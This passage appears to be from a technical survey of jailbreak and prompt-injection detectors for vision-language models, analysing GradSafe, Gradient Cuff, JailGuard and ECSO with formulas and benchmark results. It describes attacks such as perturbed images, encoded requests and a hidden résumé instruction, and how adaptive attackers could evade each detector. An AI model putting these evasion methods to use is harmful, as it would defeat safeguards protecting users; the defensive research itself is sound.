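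GradSafe-Adapt detects some attacks unlike its training data much better than others. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained it on the text prompts of ToxicChat and tested it on image attacks against three VLMs. For MML, which hides a request in encoded form, its AUROC was above 99% on every model. For JOOD, which transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, its AUROC on CogVLM was only 54%.

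On LLaVA, GradSafe-Adapt did far worse than chance against UMK, which combines a perturbed image with optimised text. Its AUROC was 5.6%, so the attack scored lower than a harmless prompt in about 94% of pairs. Plain GradSafe had an AUROC of 3.5%. Liang and colleagues describe that result as near random, but a random detector would score 50%. The attack had shifted the gradients systematically away from those of the unsafe references. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because the detector would then miss the attacks that it currently ranks correctly.

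### When the prompt contains an image

In a VLM, the loss becomes −log P("Sure" | image, question). The forced reply comes after both the image and the question, so the image can affect the gradient wherever it appears in the prompt. The same question can therefore get a different score with a malicious image than with a clean one.

The effect is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The gradient for that matrix is a sum over all positions in the prompt:

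gradient of W = sum over positions t of e(t) × h(t)ᵀ

Here h(t) is the activation vector that enters the layer at position t, and e(t) measures how the loss would change if the layer's output at that position changed. Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the activation vectors. An image often fills hundreds of positions, and each adds a term to the sum. The image also changes the activations at later text positions, which alters the terms from the question.

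This sensitivity may not help detection. The original reference prompts are text, so their stored gradients contain no terms from an image, and even a harmless picture might shift the score for reasons unrelated to safety. Liang and colleagues kept GradSafe's default references, and its average AUROC over six attacks was 94% on Qwen2.5-VL but only about 63% on LLaVA and 64% on CogVLM. The pattern that Xie and colleagues found in Llama-2 evidently doesn't hold equally well in every VLM.

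The intuition behind GradSafe also suggests that it will miss attacks that safety training gives the model no reason to refuse. When the personnel manager asks for a neutral summary of a résumé, "Sure" is an acceptable reply, even if there is a hidden instruction to praise the candidate.

### How much depends on the references

In *VLMGuard*, Fang and colleagues took GradSafe's two unsafe references from the pool of unlabelled prompts they had collected to train their own detector. About 0.5% of the prompts in each pool were malicious. The smallest pool had 4 among 981, so two prompts drawn at random would both be malicious only about once in 80,000 tries. They must therefore have used labels to choose the references. Fang and colleagues rightly call the two examples an inherent requirement of GradSafe, but elsewhere they describe GradSafe as a baseline without access to malicious information.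 An operator would need at least two confirmed attacks to use it, which is little compared with the data needed to train a guard model.

The choice of those two prompts matters. Xie and colleagues drew unsafe references at random from a set of ten and repeated the XSTest experiment ten times for each number of references. With two, the average AUPRC was 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five, the average rose to 0.928 and the standard deviation fell to 0.022. Using all ten gave 0.932. Varying the safe references barely changed the result, with averages of 0.934 or 0.935. GradSafe uses the safe prompts only to help choose the slices, but it also compares the gradient of every new prompt with the average unsafe gradient.

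Using more than two unsafe references also makes the search for slices a stricter test of whether unsafe prompts produce similar gradients, because GradSafe compares each reference with an average that includes the reference itself. Two gradients of equal length at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0 to each other, but each has a similarity of 0.71 to their average. With ten such gradients, the similarity to the average falls to 0.32.

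*JailDAM* (2025), which presents another detector for VLMs, criticises this kind of dependence more generally. It argues that a method that compares safe and unsafe inputs must be able to adapt to attacks outside its predefined unsafe examples. Its own detector learns only from safe prompts. According to *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), this makes the detector prone to flagging unfamiliar harmless inputs. JailDAM's precision fell from 95% to 57% when the test included unfamiliar harmless images. In the same paper's main test, GradSafe also wrongly flagged 64.9% of the varied harmless prompts on LLaVA and 44.7% on Qwen2.5-VL.

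Changing the safe references might not fix these false alarms, since they had so little effect in the text experiments. Using unsafe references that contain images addresses the mismatch more directly. But even if those references are chosen carefully, their average gradient represents only attacks the operator already has, and the UMK result shows that another attack can produce gradients that point in a different direction.

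### Access, cost and later detectors

Computing gradients requires a model's weights, so customers of a closed commercial model can't run GradSafe on it. Xie and colleagues couldn't test GradSafe on GPT-4 for this reason. A service could compute the score on a separate open VLM and pass only unflagged requests to the closed one. This should work best for harmful requests that any capable model can read. An image perturbed to attack the closed model may have little effect on the open one, because such images transfer poorly, and the open model's gradients might then look harmless.

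GradSafe also needs a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers to the weights. The system must keep intermediate activations in memory until this pass finishes. For a model with seven billion weights, a full gradient at two bytes per number takes about 14 gigabytes, as much as the weights at the same precision. An implementation can discard parts of the gradient as it goes, since it needs only the stored slices, which make up about 8% of all the slices in Llama-2.

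Liang and colleagues found that GradSafe took an average of 0.85 seconds per input on LLaVA and 1.08 on CogVLM, each with one data-centre GPU. On Qwen2.5-VL it took 0.87 seconds but needed four GPUs because of its memory use. *Representational Contrastive Scoring* calls gradient methods impractical for services with heavy traffic. The timings suggest that memory is a bigger obstacle than delay, since JailGuard, which generates several answers, took between 15 and 21 seconds per input on the same models. Xie and colleagues also propose using GradSafe to screen the data that customers upload to fine-tune a model. Its computing demands matter less there because nobody is waiting for a reply, so the job can run overnight.

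Newer detectors have tended to use the model's internals, as GradSafe does, but without gradients. Liang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues and *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* all propose detectors that use activations from the forward pass, which the model computes anyway. Gradient Cuff, despite its similar name, samples several answers to estimate how the model's tendency to refuse changes when the input changes slightly, and doesn't use weight gradients.

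The formula for a layer's gradient suggests why activations can be a good substitute. The vectors h(t) are activations, so part of what GradSafe measures is already available before the backward pass. The gradient adds e(t), which connects those activations to the reply "Sure". The newer detectors score higher in their designers' tests, but they were also trained on many more examples than GradSafe's four references. A fairer comparison of gradients and activations would train GradSafe-Adapt and an activation detector on the same image prompts.

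## Sampling several responses: Gradient Cuff and JailGuard

A chat model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. GradSafe ignores this variation because it uses only the fixed reply "Sure". Gradient Cuff and JailGuard generate several answers to a request, or to slightly altered copies of it, and examine how the answers vary.

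A single answer is weak evidence of how dangerous a prompt is. *The Great Pretender* (2026) criticises standard jailbreak tests for querying the model only once, because this treats a prompt that works in one attempt out of ten like one that works every time. It proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if all of a fixed number of repeated evaluations find a harmful response.

### Counting refusals

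Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the probability p(x) that a model refuses a prompt x. They define the refusal loss as

refusal loss(x) = 1 − p(x)

It is 0 for a prompt that the model always refuses and 1 for one that it always answers. The detector can't observe p(x), so it samples N answers and estimates the loss as

f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any of a short list of phrases, such as "Sorry", "I apologize" or "I cannot". This rule is crude, especially for images, because a VLM might write "I cannot read the small print on this label" about a harmless photograph, which would count as a refusal.

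The first step of Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, meaning more than half of the sampled answers were refusals. Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers, so rejection at this step requires at least six refusals.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate. The standard deviation of the estimated refusal rate is

√( p × (1 − p) / N )

With a true refusal rate of 0.5 and ten answers, this is √0.025, or about 0.16. Two checks of the same prompt could easily give refusal rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and only the second would lead to a rejection. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the first step rejects a prompt:

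| True refusal rate | Chance of at least six refusals in ten |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% |

Halving the standard deviation would take four times as many answers. The larger problem is that a good jailbreak pushes the refusal rate well below 0.5, so the first step will rarely reject it, however many answers it samples.

### Measuring how sharply refusals change

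The second step checks prompts that pass the first. Hu and colleagues plotted the refusal loss around harmless and malicious prompts and found that it changed more steeply around the malicious ones. This may be because a small change can destroy the details a jailbreak depends on, so the model refuses again, while it usually still answers a harmless request after such a change.

The steepness is the length of the refusal loss's gradient with respect to the input. Gradient Cuff can't compute this gradient exactly, because checking a finished answer for a phrase gives a yes or no with nothing to differentiate. It estimates the gradient by trial instead. It draws P random vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, multiplies each by a small number μ, and adds the result to the vector of every token in the prompt. For each altered version it samples another N answers and computes f again. The estimate is

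g(x) = sum over i of [ ( f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) ) / μ ] × uᵢ

Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt if the length of g(x) exceeds a threshold t.

Suppose f(x) is 0.9 and two random changes lower it to 0.5 and 0.8. With μ at 0.02, the value Hu and colleagues used, the two terms in brackets are −20 and −5. If the random vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the length of g(x) is √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6. The length is zero for a prompt that the model answers every time, with or without the changes.

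Gradient Cuff sets its threshold t from harmless prompts alone, so unlike GradSafe, it needs no confirmed attacks. The operator chooses the largest acceptable share of harmless prompts to refuse, for example 5%, or 50 out of 1,000. If the first step rejects 10 of them, the second may reject 40 more, so the operator sets t to the 41st largest gradient length among the remaining prompts.

Sampling error affects the second step too, because each difference in the formula is between two estimated refusal rates. If the true refusal rate is 0.5 and the random changes don't affect it, the difference still has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and dividing by 0.02 raises that to about 11.

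The published scores indicate how much this matters. In one analysis, the thresholds were 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna, another open chat model. The median and upper quartile for GCG prompts on Llama-2 were both 1,013.24, which suggests that this is the maximum score, reached if all ten answers switch from compliance to refusal under every random change. On that scale, Vicuna's threshold corresponds to a typical change of about 13 percentage points in the refusal rate, but sampling error alone could produce a change of 22 points. A prompt that Vicuna refuses half the time would therefore probably exceed the threshold even if the random changes had no effect.

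The second step thus partly measures whether the model gives mixed responses, refusing a request in some samples and answering it in others. This needn't hurt detection, because ordinary requests rarely get mixed responses. But harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are at risk of being flagged, because they could produce both occasional refusals and a large estimated gradient. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) warns that a defence can look strong overall and still lead to contradictory decisions on harmless prompts that mean nearly the same thing.

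### Six text attacks on two older models

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They turned 100 harmful requests into jailbreaks with six methods. Among these, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP rewrite the request, Base64 encodes it as a string of letters and digits, and the translation attack puts it into German, French, Swedish or Chinese. The test also used 100 harmless requests from a public site where people compare chatbots. The researchers set the thresholds to allow 5% of the harmless validation prompts to be refused.

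| Prompts | Refused with Llama-2 | Refused with Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 100% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average of the six | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless | 2.2% | 3.4% |

These figures include refusals by the model itself after a prompt has passed both steps, so they overstate what the detector does alone. With no defence, Vicuna refused 23% of the attacks. The first step raised this to about 30%, and adding the second raised it to 74%. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the refusal rate reached 70% with the first step alone.

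A perplexity filter stopped all the GCG prompts on both Llama-2 and Vicuna, but only 1.4% of the AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna. Averaged over the six attacks, it stopped 73% of prompts on Llama-2 and 40% on Vicuna, with a false-positive rate of 5% to 6%.

The phrase list also overstates how often the attacks succeed. With no defence on Vicuna, 77% of the attacks got an answer without a refusal phrase, but GPT-4 judged only 46% of them successful. With Gradient Cuff, GPT-4 judged 13% successful, so the improvement doesn't depend on the phrase list.

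A smaller test on two newer models shows how the second step can help when refusals are rare. With no defence, Qwen2-7B refused 3% of the Base64 prompts and Gemma-7B refused 1%. Gradient Cuff raised these rates to 100% and 66%. Some of the extra refusals may be apologies for not understanding the altered text, which would also match the phrase list used to count refusals.

Hu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detector. They changed PAIR so that it treated a rejection by Gradient Cuff as a failed attempt and tried again, and they changed GCG to search for a suffix that worked on noisy copies of the prompt as well as on the original. The adapted PAIR attack cut the share of attacks stopped on Vicuna from 69% to 36%. In the other five combinations of model and attack, the share fell by at most about five percentage points. The adapted GCG attack lowered the gradient, but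 most prompts stayed well above the threshold.

### JailGuard alters the image and compares the answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, assume that an attack is more fragile than a harmless request, so small alterations to the input should make the model's answers to an attack differ more. The method doesn't need the model to refuse. Their 2025 journal version covers both text and images.

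JailGuard can alter an image in ten ways: flip it horizontally, flip it vertically, rotate it, crop and resize it, black out a small area, blur it, convert it to greyscale, shift its brightness and hue, reduce the number of colour levels, or invert its brightest pixels. By default it makes eight copies, choosing rotation 34% of the time, blurring 45% and fewer colour levels 21%. For text, it inserts punctuation or mask strings, or translates the prompt into another language and back.

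The model answers every copy. JailGuard converts each answer into a vector by averaging standard vectors for its words, then compares every pair of answers i and j with cosine similarity:

Sᵢⱼ = cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Next it divides each answer's similarities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities:

Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + SᵢN)

Two answers that resemble the rest of the group in the same way have similar lists Q. JailGuard measures the difference between two lists with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

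Dᵢⱼ = sum over k of Qᵢ(k) × log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

The detector flags the request if any Dᵢⱼ reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text.

Suppose three copies of an image produce two identical answers and a third with a similarity of 0.9 to the others. The list for the first answer is (0.345, 0.345, 0.310) and the list for the third is (0.321, 0.321, 0.357). The divergence between them is about 0.005, so the request passes. If the third answer is a refusal with a similarity of only 0.4 to the others, the lists become (0.417, 0.417, 0.167) and (0.222, 0.222, 0.556). The divergence is about 0.32, far above the threshold.

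JailGuard needs an extra rule for attacks that fail on every altered copy. The answers would then all be refusals with almost no divergence, so it flags a request whenever every answer contains a refusal phrase.

### What the 2025 version found

Zhang and colleagues tested text prompts on GPT-3.5, with 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts. They tested image prompts on MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, with 400 attacks and 600 harmless prompts. Half of the image attacks were perturbed jailbreak images, and the other half had harmful keywords written in the picture. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

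| Test | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, default alterations | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.1% |
| Images, default alterations | 88.3% | 20.7% | 82.9% |
| Images, greyscale only | 76.8% | 16.0% | 81.1% |

Flagging one in five harmless image requests would be too many false alarms for most services. The scores may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of alterations using 70% of the data, then reported results on the full set. They also included only attacks that had worked on the model under test, whereas Alon and Kamfonas label prompts by intention.

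JailGuard's TPR on text fell from 86% to about 42% when the team kept the same altered copies but counted refusals instead of measuring divergence. Many of the missed attacks were injections, which rarely lead to a refusal even when they fail. In one example, text injected into a scam message makes a spam filter answer "Not spam". If an alteration breaks the injection, the filter returns to its normal verdict, and JailGuard can detect that change.

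Open-ended requests cause many of the false alarms. "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram" has many good answers, so the model's responses diverge even without an attack. A request to write a story about a photograph would probably cause the same problem.

Generating more copies doesn't solve this. A single pair of dissimilar answers triggers the alarm, and the number of pairs grows from 28 with eight answers to 496 with 32. Increasing the number of copies from 2 to 32 raised the TPR on images from 60% to 100%, but accuracy for most alterations peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell.

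A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, where it picks the most probable token each time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) repeated 700 text prompts this way, and the answer changed in 6.3% of cases. This happens because processing prompts in different batches slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Answers that differed typically matched for the first 448 characters. Greedy decoding therefore reduces variation unrelated to the altered image but doesn't remove it.

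### Which image attacks escape

Gradient Cuff works only if the model sometimes refuses the request or an altered version of it. In the résumé attack, the model answers the personnel manager's question every time, so f is 1 for the original prompt and for every altered version, and the estimated gradient is zero. Lowering the threshold can't help, because an ordinary question gets the same score. The same applies to any meta-instruction that safety training doesn't lead the model to refuse.

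Gradient Cuff would also miss a jailbreak image strong enough to make the model comply in every sample, even under small random changes, because the refusal loss would be flat. Attacks that *The Great Pretender* would count as consistent successes are therefore harder for Gradient Cuff to detect than unreliable ones.

On a VLM, a detector that adds noise only to the text tokens' vectors leaves the image's vectors exactly as the attacker intended. Adding noise to the image's vectors too would test whether the attacker's perturbation is fragile, but the threshold would then have to come from harmless prompts with images.

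JailGuard relies on alterations that break the attack but leave answers to harmless images mostly unchanged. An attack written in legible words can survive them, since the words remain readable in greyscale and often after a slight blur. Rotating the image or covering part of it with a black patch is more likely to disrupt the words. But an alteration strong enough to hide an instruction in a résumé may also hide the candidate's job history, in which case summaries of a harmless résumé would be inconsistent too.

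Even if the instruction fails in some copies, the divergence may be too small to notice. A neutral summary and a favourable one would describe the same education and jobs in many of the same words, so averaging the word vectors could make the two answers look nearly identical, even though only one recommends an interview. The scam example is much easier to detect because the answer is short and the attack reverses it. JailGuard's test included no quiet image attacks like the résumé one.

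JailGuard is better suited to perturbed jailbreak images if blurring or reducing the colours disrupts the pixel pattern. But an attacker who knows the alterations could optimise the image so that altered copies also work. The adapted GCG attack on Gradient Cuff tried something similar and mostly failed, but an attacker would probably have more freedom to change pixels than tokens. The adaptive test of JailGuard covered only text prompts that distracted the detector from the important sentences, and these lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points.

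### The cost in model calls

Gradient Cuff samples N answers to the original prompt and N to each of P altered versions, so it needs up to

N × (P + 1)

answers per prompt. With N and P both at 10, that is 110, before the user receives anything. A prompt that the first step rejects needs only ten. If the budget is smaller, more random changes are worth more than more answers per change. In one test by Hu and colleagues, going from 10 to 40 answers raised the average TPR by 13.7 percentage points when they increased P, and by 2.6 when they increased N.

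JailGuard needs eight answers by default. Zhang and colleagues suggest four to six when resources are limited, at some loss of accuracy.

| | Gradient Cuff | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed for detection | 10 if the first step rejects, otherwise 110 | 8 |
| Access needed | The vectors that enter the language model | Ordinary requests and answers |
| Data for the threshold | Harmless prompts | Harmless prompts and attacks |
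| Assumption | The model sometimes refuses | Alterations break the attack |

Processing many copies at once reduces the delay but takes more memory. Gradient Cuff raised Vicuna's average time per prompt from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and its peak memory from 26 to 42 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that JailGuard's eight answers would take one to two seconds in a single batch and cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Liang and colleagues measured much longer times on newer VLMs. JailGuard also has to encode every altered image, while Gradient Cuff can reuse the encoder's output because it makes its changes after encoding.

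Cutting the number or variety of copies can change what a test measures. Fang and colleagues ran JailGuard on VLMs with five copies and random greyscale as the only alteration, and its average AUROC was only about 61% to 62%. As Zhang and colleagues define it, random greyscale either turns the picture grey or leaves it unchanged, so the five copies contain at most two different images. Any further variation in the model's answers must come from how it generates them.

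A later detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far measures stability without generating answers. It compares an image with a fixed collection of text prompts in a CLIP-style model and records how much the matches shift under weak transformations. A small classifier combines this shift with other features, including how far the matches deviate from those of clean images. This avoids the false alarms that open-ended answers cause, but the detector may miss a hidden instruction that changes what a VLM would write without changing how the image matches the fixed prompts.

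## Asking the model to judge its own request or answer

Gradient Cuff and JailGuard infer an attack from how a model's answers vary. An operator can also ask the model whether a request or an answer is harmful. This method needs no gradients, training data or second model, and it works through the ordinary interface of a commercial VLM.

The idea comes from text-only models. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for conversations about images, describes an early version called Self-Examination, in which a language model writes an answer and then receives a fixed instruction to assess it for harm. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECSO, a defence for VLMs built around a similar check.

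### How ECSO works

In ECSO, the VLM first answers the request as usual. It is then prompted with the image, the request and its answer to judge, yes or no, whether the answer is harmful, unsafe and unethical. If the model outputs "no", the user receives the answer.

If the model flags its first answer, ECSO prompts it to describe the image and includes the user's question, so that the caption covers the details needed to answer it. The model then answers the question again, using the caption instead of the image and following an instruction to be harmless and ethical. A request that passes the check takes two model calls, and a flagged one takes four. The user can't see any of the first answer until the check has finished.

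ECSO removes the picture because VLMs tend to answer malicious requests more safely without it. Gou and colleagues gave five VLMs the 1,110 requests in the test set of VLSafe, a dataset that pairs openly malicious questions with harmless pictures. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture attached, but all five did so almost every time without it. The researchers suggest that image vectors shift the language model's input away from the inputs used in its safety training.

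### Can a model recognise its own harmful answers?

ECSO works only if a model that has just written a harmful answer can classify it as harmful. To test this, Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half safe and half unsafe. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. Five VLMs then classified the answers using ECSO's question. LLaVA-1.5-7B itself reached about 95% accuracy and ShareGPT4V-7B 96.6%, while the other three scored between 86.9% and 92.7%. Accuracy was similar with and without the picture.

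This test was easier than real traffic would be. All 500 safe answers came from ordinary questions in LLaVA's training data and all 500 unsafe ones came from two attack collections, so a judge that flagged anything about crime or violence would have scored well. The set contained no refusals of malicious requests, which a judge should pass even though the subject is dangerous. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B judged its own answers, since the other four models also judged LLaVA's.

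False alarms were rare on three benchmarks of harmless questions, at 0% to 4.6%. But two of them, MME and MMBench, ask for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, which leave little for the check to flag. On the 218 open-ended questions of MM-Vet, Qwen-VL-Chat flagged ten of its own answers and InternLM-XComposer flagged none.

The main safety test used MM-SafetyBench, which puts most of the harmful content in the picture and little in the typed text. The pictures in its default version combine a generated scene with written words. Gou and colleagues report that ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers on this version from 32.1% to 86.4%. The 32.1% appears to be a misprint, because the eight categories behind it average 48.8%, which also matches the paper's reported gain of 37.6 percentage points. The table uses 48.8%, and its last column divides each gain by the share of answers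 that were harmful at the start.

| Model | Harmless without ECSO | Harmless with ECSO | Net reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8% | 86.4% | 73% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 47.8% | 85.3% | 72% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 43.9% | 80.6% | 65% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.5% | 83.4% | 65% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 54.0% | 78.5% | 53% |

### Detection and rewriting

These gains combine the check with the rewriting that follows it. Let h be the share of first answers that are harmless, d the share of harmful answers that the check catches, and r the share of caught answers that the rewriting makes harmless. If rewriting never turns a harmless answer into a harmful one, then

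harmless answers with ECSO = h + (1 − h) × d × r

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, d × r is about 0.73. The check may have caught 73% of the harmful answers, with the rewriting never failing, or it may have caught all of them, with the rewriting failing on 27%. Many combinations in between would give the same product.

An operator could replace the rewriting with a fixed refusal. That would make r equal to 1, so the share of harmless answers would be at least as high as with ECSO, and the check alone could provide the whole safety gain. Rewriting helps when the check raises a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer to a harmless question. When Gou and colleagues tried fixed refusals on LLaVA-1.5-7B, its MM-Vet score fell only from 30.6 to 30.0, because the model raised few false alarms.

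Other experiments kept the check but changed the steps after it. LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers on VLSafe fell from 91.8% to 85.6% when the final prompt included the picture as well as the caption. The share without ECSO was about 20%, so most of the gain didn't depend on removing the picture. InternLM-XComposer's share on VLSafe rose from 81.6% to 89.0% when its original language model, from before training on images, wrote the final answer, so some of its remaining failures with ECSO came from the rewriting step.

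*DAVSP* (2025) used ECSO's check to decide when to apply a different defence, which alters the visual input to make the model respond more safely. This combination resisted substantially more malicious requests than ECSO alone. Applying the visual defence to every image raised the share of malicious requests resisted to nearly 100%, with a minor loss of ordinary performance. The further gain suggests that the check had missed some attacks.

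It can be hard to tell which step of a defense is responsible for its effect. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested ECSO on five models with harmful requests disguised in encoded text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one type of attack succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO. Adding an irrelevant picture let ECSO cut the rate to 10%, although the picture alone had little effect.

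*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) follows one request with an innocuous picture through ECSO, which ended in a refusal. The likely cause is that ECSO asked the question again with an instruction to be harmless. The refusal can't have come from turning dangerous image content into text, because the caption described only the picture. Without the picture, the harmful first answer went straight to the user.

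### Judging the request in advance

Fang and colleagues include a baseline called self-detection in their VLM tests. They cite Gou and colleagues for it, but it differs from ECSO's check. Self-detection gives the model the image and the user's text, with a warning that the request may contain an attack, and asks for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the request will cause a harmful or unsafe answer. The model hasn't answered yet, so it has to predict its answer. Self-detection's AUROC ranged from 64% to 86%, depending on the model and the benchmark mixture.

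Gou and colleagues had already compared judging answers with judging requests, using the same 1,000 cases. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Model | Judging the answer | Judging image and request | Judging caption and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.0% | 75.6% | 82.6% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 96.6% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 92.7% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 86.9% | 61.3% | 66.0% |
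| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 88.5% | 84.3% | 83.0% |

All five models did best when they judged the answer. Suppose a picture has the name of a crime written on it and the typed question asks how to do what is written there. The question contains no harmful words, and the picture alone could illustrate a news story. To judge the request, the model must read the picture, connect it to the question and predict what a compliant model would write. When it judges a harmful answer, it can read the harmful content directly as text. Replacing the picture with a caption helped four of the five models judge requests, so part of the difficulty seems to be extracting the relevant content from the image.

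In some requests, neither the text nor the image is harmful alone. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests this case separately from requests with harmful text, a harmful image or both. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts whose unsafe meaning is clear only from the image and text together. Two VLMs misunderstood these prompts and responded unsafely more often than with text-only versions.

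*MSTS* also found that some open models were "safe by accident" because they didn't understand the prompts. A check on such a model's answer would correctly find nothing harmful, but the model would probably miss the malicious intent if asked to judge the request.

Benchmarks can hide this weakness if the typed text reveals the harm. *VLSBench* (2024) found this problem in several common VLM safety tests, where training on text alone was enough to teach models to refuse. In one of Fang and colleagues' mixtures, a text-only Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters had an AUROC of 62.8% as a judge. The Qwen2.5 VLM of the same nominal size, which also received the images, reached 66.3%. A detector trained on the text-only model's activations reached 79.7%, so the typed text contained evidence that the judge didn't use.

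More recent models also struggle to combine text and image. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested eleven VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,181 scenarios. Each model responded normally under one prompt, and under another it had to state how risky the request was and which evidence in the text and image showed this, without answering the request. Normal responses had the right level of caution in only 27.6% to 52.8% of scenarios. Models gave both an appropriate response and a usable account of the evidence in 6.1% to 29.3% of scenarios.

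Li and Liu's method distinguishes models that miss a danger from models that report it correctly but still answer unsafely. Asking a model about the request before it answers can help if the model reports the danger, because the operator can then act on the report, but not if the model misses it.

### Why 95% accuracy and 66% AUROC aren't comparable

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold and on the mix of safe and unsafe cases. If self-detection gave every attack a score of 0.3 and every harmless prompt 0.1, its AUROC would be 100%. But with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag nothing, so its accuracy on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts would be 50%.

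A judge that says only yes or no has two possible scores, and its AUROC is

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, the same formula gives its accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracies of 95.0% for answers and 75.6% for requests are therefore also its AUROCs on those 1,000 cases.

Even so, they can't be compared with Fang and colleagues' results, which come from different models, attacks and harmless prompts. Fang and colleagues also label a malicious request as an attack even if the model refuses it, whereas ECSO's check should let the refusal through.

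### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator

Suppose a model answers 10% of malicious requests and also misses 10% when it acts as judge. Only 1% get through if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, but all 10% do if the mistakes are on the same requests. ECSO uses one model for both jobs, so some overlap is likely.

Gou and colleagues' results fit this concern for five other MM-SafetyBench categories, which cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. A safe answer here has to avoid political opinions or include a disclaimer and a warning about risks. LLaVA-1.5-7B rarely did this even without a picture, and ECSO raised the model's share of safe answers only from 2.2% to 2.5%. If a model hasn't learned that financial advice needs a disclaimer, it is unlikely to flag an answer without one. InternLM-XComposer improved more, from 10.7%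 to 25.0%.

In newer tests, *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that attacks still succeeded 18% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and 47% on LLaVA-1.6-7B with ECSO in place. The average for Qwen3-VL-8B hides a large difference between types of attack. One of the three types succeeded about half the time with every kind of picture, while the other two stayed below 3%.

The judge also sees the picture the attacker supplied. In the 1,000-answer test, seeing it didn't seem to reduce accuracy, but the test pictures contained no perturbations designed to manipulate a model. Gou and colleagues show one example with a perturbed image, in which MiniGPT-4's caption was hate speech against humanity. ECSO still flagged the first answer and produced a refusal.

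An attacker who knew about the check could try to optimise an image so that the model gives a harmful answer and then judges that answer harmless. Leaving the image out of the check would prevent it from influencing the verdict directly, and the 1,000-answer test suggests that accuracy would barely change. But the judge could not then tell whether the answer describes the image correctly.

### A check finds only what it asks about

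ECSO checks answers for harm, but an injected instruction can succeed without producing anything harmful. *AVERT* (2026) tested ECSO on images with injected instructions, and ECSO returned most of the manipulated answers unchanged. In one test on LLaVA, the attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average, both with and without ECSO.

When the injected instructions were harmful, ECSO reduced the success rate to between 10.0% and 53.6% on every model except LLaVA, where it again had no effect. This may be because ECSO shows the judge the image by default, so the manipulated images could also have influenced LLaVA's verdict.

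The résumé attack, whose output isn't openly harmful, would get past ECSO and probably self-detection too. An operator could instead ask a judge whether the answer goes beyond what the user requested, but the judge might see a favourable summary as a reasonable response to a strong résumé.

ECSO gives its judge the request along with the response, so the judge may wrongly flag a proper refusal because the request was harmful. *Agentic Moderation* (2025) reduces this risk by instructing its response checker to judge only the response's content. But a checker that ignores the request can't detect that the user asked for a neutral summary and got a recommendation.

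### Yes, no or a probability

An operator can't choose a lower FPR with a yes-or-no check. Self-detection asks the model for a probability, but a small model may use only a few values. Suppose it gives 0.8 to half of the attacks and a quarter of the harmless prompts, and 0.1 to everything else. Its AUROC is 62.5%, and any threshold that flags attacks also flags at least 25% of the harmless prompts.

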